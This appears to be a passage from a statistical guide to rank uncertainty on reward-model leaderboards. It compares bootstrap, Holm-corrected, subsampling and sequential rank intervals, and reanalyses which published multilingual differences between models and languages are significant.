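Many readers of a results table look first at a reward model's rank. The uncertainty of that rank depends partly on how close the other models' scores are, so a standard error next to each score is not enough to show it. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, computed 95% intervals for the scores and ranks of 45 chatbots, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score interval was 12.8 points wide, and its rank interval contained only first place. DeepSeek-V3's score interval was similar, at 14.6 points, but its rank interval ran from 9 to 20 because many rivals had nearly the same score.

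Checking whether two models' error bars overlap doesn't work either, because it ignores that both models judge the same pairs. A score near 77% on M-RewardBench has a standard error of about 0.93 points if the four sections count equally, so two 95% intervals overlap until the models are 3.7 points apart. With a discordance rate d of 0.2, however, the paired standard error is 0.99 points, so a lead of 2 points is significant.

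### Three models in Italian

Gureja and colleagues print scores for the ten models with the highest averages. In the Italian column, URM Llama 3.1 8B is third with 78.3%, Llama 3.1 70B is fourth with 76.8% and Gemma 2 9B is fifth with 76.6%.

Suppose these scores were exactly right and someone tested the models on a new set of pairs of the same size. URM leads Llama by 1.5 points, or 1.5 standard errors, so Llama would overtake URM about 7% of the time. Llama leads Gemma by 0.2 points, so Gemma would overtake Llama about 42% of the time. If the scores weighted every pair equally instead of every section, these figures would be 4% and 41%.

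The measured leads also contain errors, which makes a reversal more likely. If nothing else is known about the models, a second benchmark has about a 14% chance of reversing the order of URM and Llama and about a 44% chance of reversing the order of Llama and Gemma.

The next table shows how often each model would take each place if the measured scores were right and d were 0.2 for every pair of models. The models ranked second and sixth are about 3 points away from those ranked between them and almost never swap places with them.

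| Model | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 53% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% | 39% | 57% |

### The bootstrap for ranks

With item-level results, a tester can compute such a table without assuming a value for d:

1. Arrange the results with one row per prompt and one column per model.
2. In each section of the benchmark, draw rows at random with replacement until the section has its original size. Each row brings the results of all models with it.
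3. Compute the scores with the benchmark's own weights and rank the models.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often each model takes each rank. The middle 95% of a model's ranks is its bootstrap rank interval.

Keeping all models' results on an item together preserves the pairing. If each model had its own draw of items, the standard error of the difference between two models in the Italian example would rise from 0.99 to about 1.3 points, and the rank intervals would be too wide.

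When items form clusters, the tester draws whole clusters. When items are parallel, the tester draws source prompts once per round and uses the same draw in every language. Separate draws would ignore the dependence between translations. This would make a rank based on the average across languages look too certain, and would usually make a change in a model's rank between two languages look too uncertain.

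### Why near-ties mislead the bootstrap

If models A and B are equally accurate, one will still lead on any given benchmark by chance, typically by about one standard error. Bootstrap redraws keep that lead and add new sampling noise to it. A should come out ahead in 50% of the redraws, but the actual share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so on half of all benchmarks, one of the two models will be ahead in at least 75% of the redraws.

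A larger benchmark doesn't solve this, because the lucky lead and the noise in the redraws shrink at the same rate. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) gives the general theory and applies it to a ranking of schools. It concludes that the ordinary bootstrap understates the uncertainty of ranks when true scores are close.

Neuhof and Benjamini measured the problem in simulations with 10 or 30 models. For models that were truly tied, they counted an interval as correct only if it contained every rank the tied group occupied. For example, an interval for one of three models tied for third place had to include ranks 3, 4 and 5. Bootstrap intervals were correct 98% of the time without ties and 66% with ties.

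Those figures are averages over intervals with nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 98%. For 95% intervals and models with uncorrelated results, coverage with ties was 71% to 77% for 10 models and only 57% to 58% for 30. With 30 models, raising the number of observations per model from 10 to 200 made practically no difference to coverage.

This criterion is strict, and the bootstrap would do better if an interval had to contain only one of the tied ranks. Exact ties between separately trained reward models are rare. But models that differ by much less than a standard error produce nearly the same redraws as tied models, and the middle of a leaderboard often contains several such models.

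### Counting significant wins and losses

Neuhof and Benjamini's remedy builds the interval from paired tests. For model A in a table of M models, it works as follows:

1. Test, for each rival, whether the rival is better than A. Apply Holm's correction to these M − 1 one-sided tests at the 2.5% level, and let b be the number of significant results.
2. Test, for each rival, whether it is worse than A. Apply Holm's correction again at 2.5%, and let w be the number of significant results.
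3. A's rank interval runs from 1 + b to M − w.

The interval can miss A's true rank only if at least one of the significant results is false, which happens at most 5% of the time. Ties are not a problem, because comparing A with a model it is tied with rarely gives a significant result, so the interval stays wide.

In Italian, with ten models and d = 0.2, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are significantly better than URM, and five models are significantly worse. URM's interval therefore runs from 1 + 2 = 3 to 10 − 5 = 5. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B have the same interval. The data place these three models between third and fifth but don't establish an order among them.

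Neuhof and Benjamini use paired t-tests, but the test has to suit the benchmark. For an overall M-RewardBench score, it has to use the section weights and account for clusters.

The 95% guarantee applies to each model separately, so it covers a model that the tester named in advance but not one chosen because it came first. Covering the latter requires a guarantee that all the intervals in the table are right at once. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes both versions. An interval for one model needs only the comparisons that involve it, while intervals for all models need every comparison in the table. With ten models, the correction for one model covers two sets of nine one-sided tests, and the correction for all models covers 90 together.

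Both versions tend to be wider than necessary. In the simulations, the intervals for single models were correct 98.4% of the time with ties and 99.9% without. With 30 models, no ties and only ten observations per model, the ends of a 95% interval were 5 to 15 ranks apart on average, compared with 2 to 6 for the bootstrap. Neuhof and Benjamini note that a resampling method can replace Holm's correction and give narrower intervals when the models' results are correlated, provided the sample is large enough.

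### Redrawing fewer items

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the bootstrap but draws fewer items in each resample than the benchmark contains. If the benchmark has N items and each resample has m, the noise in the resamples grows by a factor of √(N/m) while the measured leads stay the same, so lucky leads influence the ranking less.

They set m to N^0.9, rounded down, which gives 1,294 for the 2,869 pairs of M-RewardBench. With two equally accurate models, the chance that one of them is ahead in at least 75% of the redraws falls from 50% to 32%, so the method reduces the bootstrap's overconfidence but doesn't remove it. The proof requires m/N to approach zero as N grows, and here it is still 45%. In the Italian example, Llama overtakes URM in 16% of redraws instead of 7%, and Gemma overtakes Llama in 45% instead of 42%.

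The redraws give the share of rounds in which each model takes each rank. Models that tie in a round split the ranks equally. Xu and colleagues report the middle 80% of each model's ranks as its interval, and then group the models into tiers. Starting from the top, they add the next model to the current tier if all the intervals in that tier would still share at least one rank, and otherwise start a new tier. In Italian, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each get their own tier, and URM, Llama and Gemma share the third because their intervals all contain rank 4.

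The main application in *SOTA or Luck?* is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, with results for 173 systems as of February 2026. Two systems tied for the lead at 79.2%. They ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third system, at 78.8%, did in 26.4%. Both leaders had rank intervals from 1 to 6, and the top tier contained 13 systems.

The tasks come from only 12 code repositories, and when Xu and colleagues let results on tasks from the same repository vary together, the top tier shrank from 13 systems to 4. The smaller tier is surprising because clustering usually makes rankings less certain, but 12 clusters are too few to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

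The best value of m depends on how close the models are. In simulations, much smaller redraws gave more accurate corrected scores when all models were tied, but hid real differences when the models were far apart. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring closeness by dividing the range of scores by the standard error of a single score. The ten Italian scores span about 16 standard errors, which is close to the simulated case of well-separated models. In that case, N^0.9 was within 5% of the best choice.

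### The winner's inflated score

The model at the top of a table is usually there partly because of luck, so its score overstates its true accuracy on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. It affects every benchmark used to pick a model, even if no developer has seen the items.

Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation from the same redraws. In each round, they take the model that comes first and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score in the redraw. They average this difference over all rounds and multiply it by √(m/N), because the full benchmark is less noisy than a redraw. The same calculation gives a correction for every other rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the tied leaders' score by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the correction.

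Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest, 3.86 and 3.07, were on tests with only 50 tasks, about the size of some of MM-Eval's Chat subsets.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by choosing the winner on one half of the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's first score was an average of 2.38 points too high before the correction and differed from the second score by 0.73 points after it. In a simulation with known accuracies, the correction reduced the average inflation from 1.41 to 0.21 points, while the ordinary bootstrap left 0.46. The winner's typical error fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes the average inflation but not the rest of the sampling error.

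The correction can also subtract too much when the winner is clearly ahead. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart on 500 items, the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the correction averaged 0.18 points.

The inflation can be large on the small safety subsets of multilingual benchmarks. The table gives calculated values for the winner among ten equally accurate reward models, with d = 0.2 for every pair.

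| Preference pairs | Average inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 91 | 5.1 points |
| 736 | 1.8 points |
| 2,869 | 0.9 points |

Keeping the inflation below 1 point would take about 2,370 pairs. Real models differ in accuracy, which makes the inflation smaller. An operator who picks the highest-scoring reward model can avoid the problem by measuring that model's accuracy again on new pairs.

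### How the guarantees compare

The next table applies the methods to the five highest Italian scores. The calculation includes ten models, gives the four sections equal weight and assumes d = 0.2 for every pair of models.

| Model | Score | Bootstrap, 95% | Fewer items, 80% | Holm for one model, 95% | Holm for all models, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1–3 |
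| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.8 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.6 | 3–5 | 4–5 | 3–5 | 3–7 |

Some of these limits depend on borderline test results. If the family included the more than twenty models in the full results table, Holm's threshold would be stricter, GPT-4o would no longer be significantly better than URM, and URM's single-model interval would widen to 2–5.

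The Holm intervals have a guaranteed error rate for a benchmark of any size, as long as the individual tests are valid. A statement such as "GPT-4 Turbo is the best of these models in Italian" should be based on the version for all models, which does not support it in this example because GPT-4 Turbo could be second.

An 80% interval from Xu and colleagues contains the middle 80% of a model's ranks in the redraws. They say that these intervals don't provide simultaneous confidence coverage. They prove that if models fall into tiers of exactly equal accuracy, with clear gaps between the tiers, the method finds the right tiers once the benchmark is large enough. The proof gives no error rate for a benchmark of a particular size.

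An 80% interval also makes a ranking look more certain than a 95% interval would. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier grows from 13 systems at 80% to 15 at 90%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. Anyone comparing two leaderboards should check that their intervals use the same level.

Models in different tiers do not necessarily differ significantly either. A model starts a new tier when its interval no longer contains the ranks shared by all models in the tier above, but its interval can still overlap with most of theirs. Tiers are useful for describing a crowded table, but a tester still needs a paired test to claim that one model is better than another.

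### Predicting a rank in a new language

Someone choosing a reward model for a language outside the benchmark may want to know where the model would rank there. Neuhof and Benjamini's method for new tasks can answer this if each language counts as a task. For a model tested in N languages:

1. Compute the model's 95% rank interval in each language with Holm's correction.
2. Choose a, the extra risk of error to accept for the step from tested languages to a new one.
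3. Sort the best ranks, meaning the lower ends of the intervals, from smallest to largest. Take the one at position (N + 1)a/2, rounded down.
4. Sort the worst ranks in the same way and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − a/2), rounded up.

The resulting prediction interval contains the model's true rank in a new language with a probability of at least 95% minus a.

URM Llama 3.1 8B, for example, ranks third among the ten models in 11 of the 22 language columns, fourth in five, fifth in five and ninth in Hebrew, where it scores only 64.0%. Again assuming d = 0.2, setting a to 0.5 gives a prediction interval of 3 to 6 for a new language, but the guaranteed probability that the interval contains the model's rank is only 45%. With the smallest useful a for 22 languages, 2/23, the interval is 2 to 9 and the guarantee is 86%. A 95% guarantee requires at least 40 languages, unless the interval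 covers all ten ranks.

The guarantee is conservative. In simulations with a = 0.5, prediction intervals contained the true rank between 69% and 99% of the time. Neuhof and Benjamini also tested the method on 15 language models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. They built the intervals from 47 subjects, and coverage on the other ten was at least 45% for every model.

A wide prediction interval can mean that there is too little data to rank the model in any language, or that the model's rank really changes from language to language. A paper should therefore also report the intervals for individual languages.

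Like other claims about languages in general, the prediction assumes that the tested languages and the new one are independent draws from the same population. Parallel benchmarks reuse the same prompts across languages, but this doesn't matter because the proof only requires the new language's interval to behave like those of the tested languages. The selection of languages is a bigger problem. M-RewardBench includes five closely related languages (Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, French and Romanian) but none native to sub-Saharan Africa. The prediction of 3 to 6 might be reasonable for Catalan, but the guarantee does not extend to Yoruba.

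### Watching a leaderboard as results arrive

All the intervals so far assume that the tester fixes the number of items in advance and computes the intervals once. But people often look at a leaderboard while results are still coming in, and may stop when the order seems clear. Stopping then has the same flaw as adding pairs until a lead becomes significant.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Rank intervals based on Holm's correction included at least one false statement in 30% of runs with McNemar's exact test and in 51% with its normal approximation. When they checked the ranking only once, at a planned point, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%. With 200 checks, their own method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

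Their method measures evidence with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, on every item, stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on model A doing better than model B. If only A is right, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ. If only B is right, it is multiplied by 1 − λ, and otherwise it stays the same. If A is no better than B, the capital isn't expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the capital as often as they like without making the result invalid. The best λ depends on how far A leads B, which is unknown, so the method averages the capital of five gamblers who use fractions from 0.03 to 0.5.

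This protection makes it harder to establish a lead. In the earlier Turkish example, A won 62 of the 100 discordant pairs, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 2.1%. The same results give an average capital of about 6.6, well short of 20.

For a whole leaderboard, the method tests every possible order of the models, including ties. Each order implies that certain models are not better than certain others, and the method bets against those implications. If the order is true, these bets should not make money. When their average capital reaches 20, the method permanently rejects the order. A model's rank interval covers every rank the model has in the remaining orders. Three models have 13 possible orders and eight have 545,835, so larger tables need a shortcut, which may establish fewer differences. With probability at least 95%, the intervals for all models are correct at every look.

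Khosravi and Huo also derive tiers from the differences they established. A model in the third tier has at least two models above it in a chain of established differences, so its true rank is third or worse. Unlike the tiers on SWE-bench Verified, these have a guaranteed error rate. The tiers don't show that every model in the first tier is better than every model in the second.

The method can save a lot of computation because a tester can stop evaluating a model once its result is clear. On existing data for 395 language models, identifying the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, and identifying the top 20 took 31%. The savings could be useful for LLM judges, which cost more to run than classifiers.

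Those savings concern the ranks that the models would have after completing the whole benchmark. Predicting those ranks is easier than establishing which models would rank highest on an unlimited supply of similar items. Khosravi and Huo's method can do both, but the tester has to choose the right version. To make a claim about reward models in Turkish, the tester must treat the items as a sample and combine clustered items. For example, the six versions of a coding problem can become one item, scored as the average of the six results.

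The guarantee holds only under some practical conditions. All models must judge the same items in the same order, and on a fixed benchmark the tester must randomize that order before starting. If the items arrived section by section, an early lead might only reflect strength in the Chat section. Once testing stops for a model, it cannot resume. The list of models must also be final before the first result, so a public leaderboard that accepts new reward models every week does not qualify.

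## Which published differences between models and languages survive

The full results table of M-RewardBench lists scores for 23 reward models in 22 language columns, without error bars. Newer models have overtaken these 23, but people still cite the conclusions drawn from the older models' scores.

The calculations below test those conclusions, assuming equal weight for the four sections, independent pairs, and a discordance rate d of 0.2 or 0.3 between two models. The standard error of a difference is then 0.99 or 1.22 points, and z is the lead divided by its standard error. The table shows the lead needed for significance after a Bonferroni correction.

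| Family of tests | Tests | z needed | Lead needed, d = 0.2 | Lead needed, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison named beforehand | 1 | 1.96 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Two models, 22 languages | 22 | 3.05 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Ten models, one language | 45 | 3.26 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 23 models, one language | 253 | 3.72 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Ten models, 22 languages | 990 | 4.05 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 23 models, 22 languages | 5,566 | 4.44 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

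Item-level results would replace these assumptions with the actual d for each pair of models in each language, the scores by section, and how far a lead recurs across the six versions of a coding problem. Gureja and colleagues released their data and code, so anyone can rerun the open models. Zhou and colleagues have since run four of the ten best models on the same benchmark, although they had the judges grade each answer separately instead of comparing two.

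### Gaps between models in one language

In Turkish, the 23 models score between 54.9% and 82.9%. About 175 of the 253 pairwise differences are significant after correction with d = 0.2, and about 170 with d = 0.3. The table therefore separates strong models from weak ones well.

Only one of the 22 gaps between adjacent models in the Turkish ranking reaches the 3.7 points needed to separate them. Llama 3 70B scores 69.4% and Command R+ scores 64.9%, and with d = 0.3 even that 4.5-point gap is slightly too small. The eleven models from Command R+ down to Llama 3.1 8B are within five points of one another, so their exact order means little.

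GPT-4 Turbo beats GPT-4o in all 22 languages, by 0.9 points in Greek and 3.9 in Hindi. With d = 0.2, the lead is significant under Holm's method in five languages: Hindi, Arabic, Turkish, Korean and Chinese. The average lead is 2.4 points, with a standard error between 0.2 and 1.0, depending on how strongly results on translated items are correlated. The claim that GPT-4 Turbo is better on average is therefore much safer than the claim that it is better in Greek or Portuguese.

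First place on MM-Eval is less secure. In Son and colleagues' results, the classifier Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 averages 76.2% across the five subsets, weighted equally, and GPT-4 averages 74.6%. The 1.6-point lead has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points, so z is about 2, below the 3.4 that a comparison among all twelve models would require. The lead also comes entirely from Safety, where Skywork scores 81.7% and GPT-4 42.6%. On the other four subsets, GPT-4 averages 82.6% and Skywork 74.8%.

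### Leads that change direction

Gemma 2 9B, an LLM judge, averages 76.6% across languages on M-RewardBench, and the classifier URM Llama 3.1 8B averages 76.2%. Each leads in 11 languages. The table lists the seven largest gaps.

| Language | Leader | Lead (points) | z, d = 0.2 | z, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | Gemma | 11.0 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| Hindi | Gemma | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Chinese | URM | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
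| Romanian | Gemma | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Greek | Gemma | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Vietnamese | URM | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Spanish | URM | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The Hebrew lead remains significant after every correction, since it would be 7.7 standard errors even if the two models' errors were completely unrelated. After correcting for the 45 comparisons among ten models in one language, the Hindi lead is significant if d is 0.2 but falls just short if d is 0.3. After correcting for 990 comparisons, it is not significant at either value. The Greek lead falls just short of the Bonferroni threshold for 22 languages, so it would be significant only if that comparison had been chosen beforehand.

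Gemma's higher average depends on Hebrew alone. Without that language, URM would be ahead by 0.1 points.

URM's lead in Chinese makes it plausible that these two models change order between languages. With d = 0.2, a tester could claim the reversal only if they had chosen the two models in advance. The Chinese lead is too small to support the claim if someone noticed it while scanning the whole table, because that involves a family of 5,566 tests.

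Other reversals in the table are far stronger. The classifier Tülu 2.5 13B leads the judge Aya Expanse 8B by 9.0 points in Spanish and trails it by 7.8 in Greek. Both differences remain significant after correction for all 5,566 tests, even assuming the models' errors are unrelated. The general finding that reward model rankings change between languages is therefore well supported, although most of the individual changes are not.

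CARB, a newer test of cultural awareness by Zhang and colleagues, contains a similar case. The classifier INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B leads Qwen3-235B by 6.0 points in English and trails it by 14.1 in Vietnamese. With about 860 items per language, the Vietnamese difference clearly exceeds sampling error. The English difference remains significant after correction for ten models and ten languages if d is 0.2, but not if d is 0.3. Qwen3-235B's narrow overall lead over GPT-4.1 is within sampling error.

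### How much one model varies between languages

In the M-RewardBench table, Tülu 2.5 13B's scores range from 56.3% in Hindi to 75.2% in Portuguese. Their variance across languages is 41.6 squared percentage points. Sampling error could account for at most about 1.1 of that, so this model's accuracy clearly depends on the language.

GPT-4 Turbo's variance is 0.7. If it had judged separate items in each language, luck alone would produce a variance of about 0.7 (about 0.5 if every pair counted the same), and there would be no reason to think that its accuracy varied. But the items are parallel. A hard prompt lowers the score in every language at once, which doesn't spread the scores apart. Only verdicts that change between translations do that. With equally weighted pairs, the variance expected from luck is

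d / 2n

where n is the number of pairs and d is now the average discordance rate between two languages for the same model. With the section weights, a d of 10% would give an expected variance of about 0.25, and the observed 0.7 would then be strong evidence of real differences.

The results table doesn't include d, so it can't show whether GPT-4 Turbo's results differ significantly between languages. The differences are significant if d is below about 20%, which corresponds to a Cohen's κ above about 0.3. The κ values that Gureja and colleagues plot for each model would help if they were calculated from whether each verdict was right or wrong. Rerunning the model and applying Cochran's Q would test the differences directly.

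Eight other models, with variances between 0.9 and 1.5, are similarly unclear. One of them is Qwen1.5 4B, whose low variance isn't a sign of quality, because it scores about 53% on average and so is nearly guessing in every language. Twelve models have variances of 3.1 or more, which sampling error can't explain even after correction for 23 tests.

Gureja and colleagues conclude that LLM judges vary less between languages than other reward models. In their table, the 14 judges have variances from 0.7 to 8.6 and the four classifiers have variances from 11.8 to 41.6, so the claim holds for these classifiers. The type of model may not be the cause, since the underlying language models differ too. The two judges with the highest variances are versions of Mistral 7B, and an implicit reward model built on Mistral 7B has a variance of 17.6.

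In MM-Eval's Safety subset, too, chance could explain most of one model's spread across languages but not another's. For GPT-4o, the printed standard deviation across ten languages is 5.5 points, which matches the per-language scores. With about 91 separate items per language, chance alone would give 5.1. For Tulu-v2.5-13b, the printed figure is 23.2, but the per-language scores give about 25. Both are far above the 5.1 that chance would give. This model prefers the safe answer in 9% of the Galician pairs and 80% of the Thai ones.

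GPT-4o's spread doesn't prove that it is equally accurate in every language. The harmful prompts come from a single English source, and each language has nearly the same number of them, so most probably recur across languages. If results on two language versions of the same prompt correlate above about 0.37, even GPT-4o's differences between languages are significant.

Son and colleagues also compute a consistency index from their parallel subset in 122 languages. For each language, they subtract the average score of the rejected answers from that of the chosen ones. They then divide each difference by the largest one and average the results, so a perfectly consistent judge should get 1.0. The proprietary judges score about 0.8 or higher, and most open models score 0.6 or lower.

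With 50 items per language, however, the largest of 122 differences will be partly due to chance. If the true difference were 2 points in every language, measured with a standard error of 0.2, the largest measured difference would be about 2.5, and this perfectly consistent judge would get an index of only 0.8. Parallel items weaken the effect because the chance variation they share moves the measured differences in all languages together. The best judges may still be closer to consistent than the index suggests, but the gap between them and the open models is harder to explain this way.

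### The drop from English

The ten best models on M-RewardBench all score lower in translation than in English. Averaged over the four sections, the published drop is 1.9 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 9.7 for URM and 5.0 for the ten models together. With d = 0.2, the ten-model average drop is at least five standard errors, but GPT-4 Turbo's drop is of borderline significance.

The drops in individual sections are less certain. Of the 40 combinations of model and section, 12 are significant after correction. Four of these are in Safety:

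- BTRM Qwen 2 7B: 11.7 points
- Tülu 2 13B DPO: 11.5 points
- Command R+: 9.6 points
- Llama 3.1 70B: 8.5 points

Two more differences are in Reasoning, and they are less certain because the coding problems are clustered. Llama 3 70B scores 2.9 points higher in Safety when the pairs are translated, a difference within sampling error.

Gureja and colleagues write that the average loss in Chat-Hard is 5.96 points, but their table gives 5.60 for Chat-Hard and 5.96 for Safety. The average loss in Chat is 6.22 points, but the seven judges lose 1.7 points on average and the three other models lose 17.1.

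The small losses in Chat may come from a difference in the pairs tested rather than from language. Gureja and colleagues removed English-specific items, and the pair counts imply that these included 62 of 358 Chat pairs and 49 of 456 Chat-Hard pairs, but only four Safety pairs and one Reasoning pair. Their English scores appear to include the removed pairs. If a judge was 10 points more accurate on the removed Chat pairs than on the others, including them would raise its English Chat score by 1.7 points. The Safety drops don't have this problem because so few Safety pairs were removed.

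Scores also drop on a second translation of RewardBench, but by a very different amount. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) translated the benchmark into four languages themselves for *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on both versions.

| Language | M-RewardBench | Hong and colleagues | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 80.4% | 1.5 |
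| Italian | 81.3% | 78.6% | 2.7 |
| Korean | 79.2% | 75.2% | 4.0 |
| Chinese | 79.8% | 72.1% | 7.7 |

GPT-4o's score drops from English to Chinese by about 5 points on M-RewardBench and by 14.6 on the other version. Sampling error is far too small to explain the difference between these drops. The translations, the prompts, the removed items and the version of GPT-4o may all contribute. The 5-point loss is therefore a result about one translated benchmark, and testing more of its items would not make it more general.

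The drop is smaller in newer models. Anugraha and colleagues report 90.8% in English and 89.2% on M-RewardBench for mR3-Qwen3-14B, a judge trained on 72 languages. GPT-OSS-120B loses 1.3 points and Qwen3-4B loses 3.5. Multilingual training seems to help. R3-Qwen3-14B, a related model trained only on English data, scores 0.2 points higher than mR3-Qwen3-14B in English and 1.1 points lower on M-RewardBench. The English difference is negligible, but the M-RewardBench difference is probably real unless results on translations of the same item are very strongly correlated.

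### Which languages are hardest

Gureja and colleagues write that reward models score highest in Portuguese, with an average of 68.7%, and lowest in Arabic, with 62.8%. But averaging the columns of their table gives 70.5% for Portuguese and 66.1% for Arabic. Five languages score below Arabic: Turkish (65.6%), Greek (65.0%), Hindi (64.7%), Hebrew (64.4%) and Persian (64.1%).

The paper mentions 25 selected models in one place and 24 evaluated models in another, but its table has only 23. A missing model can't explain the printed Arabic average of 62.8%, because a 24th model would need a score of −12% to bring the average down that far. The printed figures may come from an earlier set of results.

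Portuguese ranks first, but Spanish and French are within 0.2 points of it, so the order of these three languages is not meaningful. The 6.3-point gap between Portuguese and Persian is at least five standard errors.

Explaining such gaps is harder because each language is a single data point, and there are only 22. Gureja and colleagues group the languages in three ways.

**Resources.** Each language has a class from 0 to 5, based on how much data is available for it. On the recalculated averages, languages in class 5 score 69.4%, those in class 4 67.7% and those in class 3 66.8%. A test for a trend gives a p-value of about 5%, even when it treats related languages as independent. Chinese is the only language in the table with a class below 3, and only for one of its two scripts. The benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about low-resource languages.

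Six of the eight language families have one language each, so the claim that Turkic languages score low is based only on Turkish. The highest- and lowest-scoring languages in the table, Portuguese and Persian, are both Indo-European. Gureja and colleagues name Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan as the best families, but Austronesian, represented only by Indonesian, scores slightly higher than both.

Grouping the languages by script has the most support. The 14 languages in Latin or Cyrillic script average 69.0% and the other eight 65.7%. Among the Indo-European languages, all 11 in Latin or Cyrillic script score at least 68.1%, while Greek, Hindi and Persian score 65.0% or less. If scores were unrelated to script, a split this clean would have a 1 in 364 chance of occurring. However, script is associated with other differences, such as how much text a model saw in training, and Turkish scores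 low despite using the Latin script.

The script effect is 1.1 points for GPT-4 Turbo but 10.5 for Tülu 2.5 13B. Averages over 23 models from 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to which languages a current model will handle badly.

Son and colleagues report that accuracy on MM-Eval is lower in low-resource languages than in English, by 12.8% in Linguistics and 18.4% in Safety. The Linguistics figure comes only from Galician, the one low-resource language in that subset, and its 75 items differ from the 75 English ones. Most models also do worse in German than in Galician. GPT-4o scores 68.0% in German and 86.7% in Galician. The items are probably harder in some languages than in others, and the amount of text available in each language explains little here.

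In Safety, some of the differences are too large for chance.

| Model | English | Galician | Basque | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91.3% | 86.5% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 77.5% | 43.0% | 40.9% |

For both models, the losses in Basque and Swahili remain significant after correcting for comparisons across every pair of languages and all twelve models. Neither model's loss in Galician is significant. An average over these three "low-resource languages" would hide that the models have a serious problem in two of them and may have none in the third.

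The labels in these per-language tables are worth checking before use. In the table that includes URM and Tulu, the language labels for Chat, Linguistics and Language Hallucination are shifted. Readers can recognise the Linguistics scores because each is a multiple of 1/75. The Reasoning and Safety labels appear correct.

On reasoning, models show the opposite trend and score higher in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues suspect that the model that wrote the solutions makes more convincing mistakes in high-resource languages, which would make those pairs harder to judge. Scores on CARB don't simply rise with a language's resources either. Zhang and colleagues report higher scores for high-resource languages, but the ten best models they tested average 74.4% in Thai, 71.6% in English and 70.9% in Spanish. Each language has its own questions, so these averages can't establish that Thai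 is easier.

### Better translations and English training data

Gureja and colleagues compared two machine translations of their benchmark. Scores were 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate than with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model whose output they consider worse. In a single language, a 1-point gain would not be significant. Averaged over the languages, a 3-point gain is clearly significant, and a 1-point gain may be, depending on how strongly the results on translated items are correlated. The gain appeared in all types of reward model, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they judged the same items. The broader claim that reward models do better with better translations is also based on only two translation systems.

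M-RewardBench's extra test, in which models choose the better of two translations, supports even fewer comparisons. It has 100 pairs for each direction and level of difficulty. GPT-4o comes first with 82.5% and GPT-4 Turbo second with 82.2%, but the standard error of their difference is about 1.3 points. Gureja and colleagues write that on the hard pairs, models find translations into German more difficult to judge than translations from German. Only 7 of the 23 models show this pattern, and on average the models score 2.9 points higher on translations into German. The gap between easy and hard pairs is large enough to be reliable, at about 20 points for GPT-4o.

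Hong and colleagues asked which language a reward model should be trained in. They translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, on each version. They tested every reward model in the target language. The reward models trained on English did better by what the paper calls an average of 3–4%. The table shows the gains in points.

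| Test language | Llama, average | Qwen, average | Llama, Chat | Qwen, Chat | Llama, Reasoning | Qwen, Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +2.6 | +7.2 | +2.0 | +6.9 | +5.4 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +3.2 | +7.6 | +6.1 | +9.4 | +3.2 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.2 | +2.3 | +12.9 | +12.2 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | +2.8 | −14.0 | −11.1 | +26.7 | +16.9 |

With d = 0.2, all eight average gains are significant after correction, though the smallest barely is. With d = 0.3, the two smallest are not. Most of the advantage comes from mathematics and code. Without the Reasoning section, the mean gain falls from 4.0 to 1.5 points. The English-trained models are much worse in Chinese conversation, and both losses remain significant after correction for all 32 combinations of base model, language and section. A developer who needs a reward model for Chinese chat would therefore draw the wrong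 conclusion from the averages.

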